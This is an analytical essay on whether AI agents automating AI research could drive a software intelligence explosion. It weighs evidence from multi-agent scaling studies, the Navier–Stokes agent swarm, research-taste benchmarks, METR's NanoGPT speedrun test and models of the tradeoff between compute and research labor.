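The highest curve is about twice as high as the lowest at 100 agents and more than 1,600 times as high at a billion. Nearly all the difference comes from extending the curves over another seven tenfold increases, where there are no measurements. Naam's comparison is a fair warning to forecasters who assume a power law will hold over that range. But it doesn't establish what a billion agents would achieve, because he also extrapolated his own curve, using experiments that relied on today's coordination methods. Naam accepts that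 the returns could change and that there is less data than he would like. He also thinks better ways of dividing up problems could help, although machine-learning problems themselves may limit how much.

The standard law describes the pace of research, while Naam is interested in how hard a problem the agents can solve. Suppose ten times as many agents add five points to a score, and each point makes research 15 percent more productive. Every tenfold increase in agents then doubles research output, which is what the standard law gives when λ is 0.3. The score rises by the same five points each time, which looks disappointing on a graph of scores against agents, even though research output follows a power law. A score that stopped rising would be much stronger evidence for Naam's view.

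### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam's other argument is about the feedback loop as a whole. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His essay uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, including Trammell.

In that model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The second is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points AI gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the second number must exceed 1/6.5, which gives their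 figure of 15 percent.

Their own estimate of 9 percent would need to rise by a factor of only 1.7. Naam estimates the product at 0.1 to 0.2, which implies that each point has raised research effort by about 1.5 to 3 percent.

Much of this gap could come from different views of how much AI helps researchers today. The 9 percent figure relies on the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic staff, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using the survey's gains over the same period would give a loop strength of roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so the loop would have to be about three to seven times stronger. Naam also points to signs that extra AI activity produces little extra research, including OpenAI data in which token use per researcher grew far more than the number of experiments.

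So Naam's figure is plausible if the lower estimates of productivity are right. But it describes the loop's recent strength, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger. Trammell's ceiling could matter later, when a lab has far more AI researchers than now. A loop could become strong enough to sustain itself, then weaken as the lab reached that ceiling. Naam expects very rapid AI progress even without an explosion, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

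### When ability rises as well

Naam's case against huge numbers of agents is mainly about copies of today's models. Smith doubts that this argument matters much while models are improving so quickly. A few copies of a new model may be able to solve a problem that a million copies of its predecessor cannot. If the older copies help to build the new model, even by doing many ordinary tasks faster, they can contribute to a breakthrough they could not have made themselves.

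*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, and its results give an idea of how much rising ability could add to the loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI helps only by getting more research work out of each unit of inference compute. *TasteVal* measures a second benefit, better research taste, which gets more progress out of each unit of experiment compute. On its tasks, this benefit doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 15 percent a point in the model's units. The effect on the loop is this rate multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments.

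If that share were 40 percent, better taste would add about 6 points to the estimate of 9 percent, just enough to reach the 15 percent threshold. Starting from Naam's lower estimate, the share would have to be 80 to 90 percent to reach it. Both calculations assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it did on the test. They may also count some benefits twice, because staff who say AI makes them more productive could already be including its help in choosing experiments.

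Trammell, too, lists better research taste among the ways that AI could speed up research without adding researchers. A lab that chose its experiments better would still have to wait for their results, but it would need fewer rounds to make the same progress.

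## Can many agents do the work of a better one?

Researchers have begun to test how far adding agents can make up for each agent's limited ability. Some split a fixed budget among different numbers of agents, and others give the same problem to stronger and weaker models. The results look contradictory at first, because AI systems now beat human experts on some research tasks but run short of useful ideas on seemingly similar ones after spending a few thousand dollars.

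### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Each team had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget as the single agent, so its members had to split that budget.

Teams helped most when the work divided naturally. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, the gain was only 9 percent. On a planning task where each step limited the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. A single agent keeps everything it has done in one memory, but team members have to summarise their work for each other, which uses tokens and loses information. They also pass on mistakes. Errors grew about 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, compared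 with about fourfold in teams whose coordinator checked the results.

Adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent could get more than about 45 percent of a task right. This threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance. But a team has less to add when one agent rarely fails, so a better model can make a team unnecessary on tasks where a team used to help.

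None of these benchmarks involves AI research. The tasks in *Infrathon* (2026) are closer, because agents try to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. One experiment compared a long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that together used the same number of GPU-hours. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each tried six tasks, and the long run did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. Short runs did about as well on operators, the individual computations that make up a model, where the best of four reached 102.6 percent of the long run's performance. The three comparisons in which short runs did better all used Opus 5.5, so the best way to divide GPU time may depend on the model as well as the task.

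A long run can build on its earlier results, whereas separate short runs all start from the same place. Agents that share results as they work should fall in between.

These comparisons keep the total budget fixed, which is the right test for a lab that has to divide its existing inference compute. When better software lets a lab run more copies on the same compute, they can be worth having even if each adds much less than the last.

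### Why cheap checking favours many attempts

Many attempts are most useful when it is cheap to tell which one worked. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing a solution, and five hundred have a 99 percent chance. With a proof checker or an automatic speed test, a lab can pick out the solution with almost no effort. Without one, somebody has to find the good answer among hundreds of bad ones, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

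A model's average success rate doesn't determine how many problems it can solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts across a large set of problems. If it has a 1 percent chance on every problem, five hundred attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. But if it has a 2 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, five hundred attempts at each will solve only about half, and more attempts won't help. An experiment with a few attempts per problem can't easily distinguish these cases. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so real attempts are less independent than this calculation requires.

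The check has to be accurate as well as easy to run, because a search through many ideas favors lucky measurements. If the speed of repeated training runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 percent, the best of a hundred changes that have no effect will look about 1 percent faster. A larger group of agents therefore has to test its most promising results more carefully.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

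Proofs suit this approach well because a computer can check any proof written in a formal language. The best-known success of a large group of agents is a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start out moving smoothly and then develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 running at once. OpenAI had first set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier ones, which concerned the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity.

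OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. While they worked, it switched them to a further-trained version of the model. It told different groups to try different approaches, and used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, by which time they had used about 130 billion tokens on the problem. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, and to check it.

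In a blog post about the announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

So a swarm can help finish an extremely hard problem in days. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did about as much work as a single agent would do in a century at the same speed. But OpenAI does not describe a run with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much of that work was necessary. A thousand agents might have found the proof a day later, a month later, or never. The closest comparison is the Euler result, where a hundredth as many agents solved a problem that OpenAI considered easier.

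OpenAI does not describe a run with a weaker model either. It says the model it used was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that model improved during the attempt. People also chose which problem to concentrate on and guided the winning group. Scientific American reported that the agents' general approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Work by two mathematicians allows a very loose comparison with weaker models. According to Willison, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on related problems for almost a year, making extensive use of AI tools already on the market. They solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, while OpenAI's agents solved the version without the force in about two days. This suggests that the newer model's ability mattered a great deal, but the problems were different, and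 OpenAI could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

### More effort from the same model

In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, runs of the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. Causation could run the other way, since an agent may continue because its search is going well. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero.

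Differences in effort explain much less of the difference in results when the models differ too. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents had up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a language model, and people rated the results. The agents that used more GPU-hours did not get better ratings, though ten agents are too few to show that extra compute had no effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each.

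### Better choices of experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test describes an experiment, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and kept them secret so that models could not learn the solutions in advance.

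Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. A model that needs half as much GPU time as the best expert to reach the same score gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. With about three experts per task, this standard is easier to beat than the best of all 24 on every task would be. The result is still striking, especially since an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

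The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025. Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if scores climb slowly late in a run, because a slightly better researcher can then match an earlier result with far less compute. Greater ability has therefore saved a lot of experiment compute but has done less to raise the best result a fixed amount of compute can produce.

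Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model could make up for lower ability by thinking more. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its total cost rose by 53 percent and its multiplier by 38 percent, although the sample was too small to rule out no gain in the multiplier. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5 but cost 42 percent more. Extra thinking can probably cover a small gap between successive models at a moderate price.

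A large gap in capability looks much harder to cover. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the best experts needed about 7 percent of its compute to match its final score. But o1 would not necessarily match the experts with 14 times as much compute, because older models like it often failed to improve much on their first working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. More capable models also get more out of additional time. After 30 GPU-hours, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with only 21 percent of GPT-5's.

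Frontier research is harder than these tasks in several ways. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between repeated experiments, then ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

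Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty GPU-hours may be too few for inventing something to be worthwhile.

*TasteVal* also doesn't test the choice of problem, where AI seems weaker. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose research using the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions researchers took but were far behind on concrete approaches. This test is a little unfair to AI, because a good idea that no human had would count as a miss. But *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than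 those in a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Ten thousand dollars on a problem that people had already worked on

Unlike the tasks in *TasteVal*, which were new, the NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that had been running for about two years when METR tested agents on it. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. By then, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

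METR (2026) started six models from the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each model had one run of up to five days and up to $10,000 for tokens and experiments. For comparison, METR estimated the human labor cost of the same progress from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Each 1 percent improvement took people very roughly 16 hours of work, and METR valued that time at $2,500.

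The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models made real gains, including about 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for GPT-5.5. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a gain of about 4 percent.

METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the model and people would make equal progress. The model makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The stronger models kept improving as they spent more, gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving almost immediately.

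Some of the real gains were also of limited use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to keep, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labor. The horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if a 1 percent improvement costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs them $1,000. METR also thinks its setup was inefficient because agents ran so many experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs. A cheaper setup would probably not have raised the largest gain by much, but better models might have. Even Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are now well behind the best models.

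### The apple-picking model

Running an agent ten times does not produce ten times the gain, even if the agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares AI research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every branch, while agents pick faster but can reach only the lower ones. Adding agents therefore clears the lower branches sooner but doesn't help them reach the higher apples.

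Let h be the share of apples that agents can reach. Spending on people and agents is x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. If agents work alone, the share of apples left on the tree can't fall below 1 − h, no matter how much the lab spends.

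Suppose that agents pick ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1. The shares picked by people alone, and by two kinds of agent alone, would be:

| Units spent | Agents that reach 30% of apples | Agents that reach 60% of apples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| 4 | 29% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| 100 | 30% | 60% | nearly 100% |

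Doubling the number of weaker agents, from two units of spending to four, adds about 3 percentage points. Replacing them with more capable agents at the same cost adds 26. People overtake the weaker agents at about 3.5 units of spending and the stronger ones at about 9. These crossing points are the expenditure horizons that METR tried to measure. A lab that can pay for both should start with agents, then switch to people when few easy gains remain.

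The model resolves much of the apparent conflict between *TasteVal* and METR's test. On *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, but on NanoGPT it made less than half the progress that METR would expect from people with the same budget. Nobody had worked on the *TasteVal* tasks before, whereas people had already improved NanoGPT 78 times, with some help from AI, when METR started its agents on it. Cunningham and Shetty describe an intermediate case, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on his own small training program, which he had tuned himself but had not opened to a crowd of competitors. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that together improved training time by 11 percent.

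A low branch is one that agents can reach, whether or not people find it easy. Some of the high branches in the speedrun were new ideas, such as Muon, a training method that contributors invented during the contest. Muon cut training time by 21 percent. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1 percent each, for example by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by depth, and counts inventing Muon as a deep contribution and upgrading a software library as a shallow one.

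Trammell's ceiling on parallel work limits how fast a lab can progress at any moment, whereas in this model an agent that cannot reach a branch will never pick its apples, however long it works. A lab could face both limits if it had more agents than it could coordinate but none that could find the next important idea.

### How firm is the limit on reach?

The sharp boundary between reachable and unreachable apples is a simplification. Suppose instead that each branch is ten times harder for agents to pick than the one below it. Ten times as many agents, or the same number picking ten times as fast from every branch, would then clear one more branch in the same time. More copies could always make up for less ability, but making up for six branches would take a million times as many agents. The stronger models in METR's test fit this version better, because each doubling of spending brought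 a similar gain, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 look more like pickers that had reached a fixed limit.

The model also assumes that one discovery does not make others easier. The Navier–Stokes work is evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents received the solution to the Euler problem and ideas from other groups before they found the proof. If agents can build on early discoveries, a large group that shares its results could solve problems that no agent could solve alone. This is the best argument for using many agents, and it is strongest where results are easy to check, so that every agent can rely on what the others have found.

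Each new generation of models can reach improvements that the last could not, so Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to bring a jump in progress with every generation, followed by diminishing returns. The jumps could become self-sustaining if the improvements that one generation finds help the next to reach enough new ones. Suppose that a generation's reach rises by 10 percentage points, and the improvements this makes possible raise the next generation's reach by 8 points, then 6.4, and so on. Without human help, the total rise would level off at 50 points. If each rise were larger than the one before, progress would accelerate instead. The outcome depends on how many useful improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer of these in the main training run, where testing an idea at full scale is expensive, than in work that agents can test cheaply,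 such as finding better prompts.

### Evidence from human researchers

Human research gives only a rough guide to how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Forecasters have considered values of λ from about 0.4 to 1.4. Ten times as many researchers would make progress 2.5 times as fast at the low end and 25 times as fast at the high end.

There is better evidence that individual researchers differ a great deal. Ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors produced 90 percent of the total speed-up, so on average each contributed about 25 times as much as each of the others. Some of that gap must come from how much time people spent and when they joined. METR estimates that before the 19th record, when most contributors were importing or adapting known techniques, a 1 percent improvement cost only about $200 of labor. The AI Futures Model's estimate of the gap in research taste alone is much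 smaller, at about four times between a top researcher and a median one.

We can't tell from either figure whether enough ordinary researchers could have found what the best ones did. The speedrun comes closest to testing this, because anyone could join and a contribution's value was easy to measure. METR found that a change invented for the contest took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent of speed-up as one copied from elsewhere, but people could supply the extra effort by working longer. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labor needed for each further 1 percent stayed about the same. In the apple-picking model, we would expect this if the pickers could reach the whole tree.

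### Growing the number of agents on one problem

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed time on one problem. That experiment would test much of this directly, but nobody appears to have published one. Kim and colleagues and *AutoScientists* gave larger groups no more compute than smaller ones. *Infrathon* did the same, and also gave its single long runs more time. METR tested one agent at a time. OpenAI used a very large group, but it changed the model, the instructions and probably the number of agents on the problem during the work.

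Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with models of different strength to find out how well extra copies make up for lower ability. If a hundred copies of an older model made as much progress as ten copies of a newer one, that would give an exchange rate between copies and ability, at least for that problem. If the older model stopped improving at a lower level however many copies ran, that would confirm Cunningham and Shetty's limit on reach. A group of 1,000 agents, each with the $10,000 budget that METR used, would cost about $10 million. OpenAI has already spent millions of dollars on a single proof, so a leading AI company could afford the experiment.

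## Does computing power for experiments limit every kind of researcher?

In METR's NanoGPT test, agents spent most of their budgets on experiments rather than tokens. A lab that ran a thousand such agents on a fixed stock of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Faster agents would only reach that limit sooner. Agents with better judgment could still help, because they would learn more from the same chips. How much speed or judgment helps depends on how well research labor can substitute for experiment compute.

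### When labor can replace compute

Economists often describe this kind of replacement with a constant-elasticity production function. Let C be experiment compute, L the labor of people and AI together, and w the weight on compute. Research effort is

R = [w·C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula has the same form as Tadepalli's for human and AI work, but σ now measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps R. If σ is exactly 1, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form used in Forethought's simulation.

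Suppose w is 0.5, C and L both start at 1, and AI then raises L to 100 while C stays at 1. If σ is 2, R rises to (0.5 + 0.5·10)², or about 30, and more labor would raise it further. If σ is 0.5, R rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98, and no amount of labor could raise it past 2.

In the second case, doubling the number of researchers again, or doubling their speed, would raise R from 1.98 to 1.99. But if better judgment made every experiment twice as informative, R would rise to 3.9, just as it would if C doubled. The AI Futures Model similarly multiplies experiment throughput by research taste.

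The ceiling can be high even when labor and compute are complements. In the same example, it is 16 if σ is 0.8 and 512 if σ is 0.9, and the AI Futures Model's median setting lies between these values. So a small error in estimating σ could change the forecast from a bottleneck that stops progress almost immediately to one that hardly matters for years.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives the conditions for a software intelligence explosion when AI can replace human researchers and software gains are used to run more copies of it. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, it becomes (1−w)λ > β, because only labor, whose share of the inputs is 1−w, is growing. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed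 human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

### The same purchases, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much compute and labour AI companies bought. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should increase its compute per employee by a factor of 10^σ, which is a hundredfold increase if σ is 2 and no increase if σ is 0. They applied this to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

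When they measured compute by the amount of computation, σ was 2.58, so labor and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its frontier models, by dividing research compute by training compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

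The results differ because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computation falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more computation per employee as it got cheaper, as they would if computation could easily replace staff. But the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still shifted their spending away from staff, as they would if they could not do without those experiments. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size or must keep enlarging them as frontier models grow.

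Each estimate's margin of error excludes 1, even after Whitfill and Wu allow for uncertainty in their data. They point out that if computation were the right measure, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer, yet it removed the whole effect, which counts against the estimate of 2.58. The other estimate relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ comes from how headcount moved with relative prices. The headcounts also include product and operations staff.

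The data also cover only changes in headcount, since companies could not hire people who were much faster or far better than any existing researcher. σ could be quite different for changes in speed or ability.

Better software can also relieve the shortage of compute. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for every training run, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If the compute needed to run AI researchers falls equally fast, labor and experiments grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β, even if the two are complements. But if the lab uses each efficiency gain to build a more capable frontier model and has to test its ideas at that new level, the number of frontier experiments stays the same. A lab could avoid this for a while by keeping its largest models at a fixed level of capability and using the compute it saves for research.

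### Why historical data cannot settle r

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), found similar problems with estimates of r, the returns to software research. For example, they estimated that OpenAI's annual growth after the release of ChatGPT, in natural-log units, was 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so the inputs together grew by about 1.15, which puts r just below 1.

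If hardware were fixed, only labor could drive an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the effective return would then be a third of r, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also had some estimates above 1, based on the number of published papers, but dividing by three brings all of them below 1. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3 to account for fixed experiment compute. If they had divided by three at that step and changed nothing else, their median r would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

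Better records would not fully solve this, because labor and compute grew together. Nobody has observed a lab whose labor rose a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same. It is also unclear which research to count as contributing to a given improvement. Language models depend on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, but a count of language-processing papers leaves that research out. Figures from AI companies leave out academia, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, which they had to assume was constant.

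They think experiments would be more informative. One would give researchers different compute budgets at random and measure how much they improve an algorithm. If those with ten times the compute made hardly any more progress, a compute shortage would matter much less than many forecasters expect. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They would also like to know how much past software progress came from better data, since a large share would make an explosion seem less likely to them. The main difficulty is cost, because testing an algorithm at frontier scale means paying for a frontier training run.

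### Five researchers' guesses

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about the same AI workforce as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with 30 copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed. In this scenario, compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company gets extra compute to run the copies. That is more compute than in a software intelligence explosion, where hardware stays fixed.

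Most of the researchers thought the time experiments take would be the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The table breaks down the overall speed-up range of about 2 to 20 times that Davidson and Houlden used as a comparison. It gives the speed-up implied by each researcher's answers, then how much they thought three changes would speed up the experimental part of a project.

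| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | A massive speed-up |
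| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

The detailed guesses don't match the overall ones. Researcher 3's three factors multiply to at least 40, twice their overall figure, so the gains must overlap or something else must hold progress back. Researcher 5's factors multiply to less than 1.5, so most of the expected speed-up must come from work outside the experiments. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to take less than four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. That would happen if the copies quickly found the improvements that need little compute and then had to wait for more compute.

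The sample is tiny and biased, with five people from the interviewers' professional networks. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The reasons the researchers gave are more useful than the numbers.

### Learning more from each chip

Some of the disagreement about bugs came from different definitions of a bug. Coding errors waste little time in the largest runs, because researchers usually find them at a smaller scale first. One researcher, though, thought it would be a significant gain to avoid experiments that work as intended but answer a misguided question. Avoiding those takes judgment as well as careful programming.

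Early stopping is easier to delegate to many ordinary copies, which could watch every experiment all the time. If half of all runs fail and a careful observer can recognise the failures a tenth of the way through, the average run uses 55 percent as much compute. The same chips can then support about 1.8 times as many experiments. Once failures are caught that early, extra observers add little. Removing bugs has a similar limit, because a lab can recover only the compute it now wastes. These changes allow more research on the same chips, but compute still limits how much.

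The researchers disagreed more about choosing experiments. One thought that people were already good at it and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments are vastly more valuable than the rest, so a better researcher might run many more of them. *TasteVal* supports the second view, at least on small, well-defined problems, where Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the GPU time.

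Smaller experiments could save far more compute than any of these changes. They are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, which fast AI programmers would reduce. But some techniques look useless in small models. Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested everything on small models could have rejected it. Good judgment about which results will carry over to larger models would reduce this risk, but researchers can only acquire that judgment by comparing small runs with large ones.

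Some improvements need little testing of this kind. A lab can develop better prompts, or better software around a finished model, without retraining it. Fine-tuning also uses a small fraction of a lab's compute, and one researcher thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips did. Another suggested having a huge number of AI workers solve problems together, then training the next model on their output. Extra copies of AI researchers would help in these areas even if compute for experiments stayed fixed, though nobody knows how much progress a lab could make before it needed a new large training run.

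### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

Naam quotes figures from OpenAI that seem to show a bottleneck already exists. Token use per researcher had risen 124-fold, but experiments per researcher only 1.6-fold. If this relationship held, each doubling of tokens would bring about 7 percent more experiments.

The comparison comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It says the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agents, but that its available compute had also grown significantly. Some of the 1.6-fold increase might therefore have happened without agents, which makes their contribution look even smaller.

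But a 124-fold increase in tokens greatly exaggerates the increase in labor, because agents were doing very little at the start. At the growth rate Emberson gives in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a 124-fold increase takes only seven months. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Even if an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a person's, total labor would have risen only about fourfold from a starting point with almost no agents. The gap between a fourfold increase in labor and a 1.6-fold increase in experiments is much smaller than the token figure suggests.

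The two figures may not cover the same people either. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but its figure for experiments covers only those who actively run them. The agents also did a lot besides preparing new experiments, such as monitoring runs and solving technical problems. If that made experiments more reliable or informative, a count of experiments would not include that improvement. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, so the data also provide almost no evidence about the value of better research taste.

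The same publication has better evidence that compute was scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved enough of them to other models to offset about 85 percent of the decline. They evidently had other uses ready for the chips. This fits the interviewee's account of a backlog, although it doesn't show how valuable the replacement experiments were. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

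### Experiments that take a fixed time

More chips would not remove every delay. Suppose a research project takes 30 days, with 20 days of thinking and coding and 10 days of waiting for training runs. Researchers who are 30 times as fast finish their own work in 16 hours, but the project still takes almost 11 days. In general, if waiting takes up a share f of the original time and researchers become s times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

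1 / (f + (1−f)/s)

In this example, f is one third and s is 30, so the project goes 2.8 times as fast. Increasing s tenfold would raise this only to just under 3.

The same calculation helps explain why Forethought's interviewees disagreed so much. Researcher 1 expected a past project to go 50 percent faster with the AI workforce, while researcher 3 expected a speedup of at least 8 to 11 times. If faster thinking were the only change, waiting would have taken up about 65 percent of researcher 1's project but only 6 to 10 percent of researcher 3's. Both could be right about their own projects, since a small change to a prompt takes far less time to test than a new way of training a large model.

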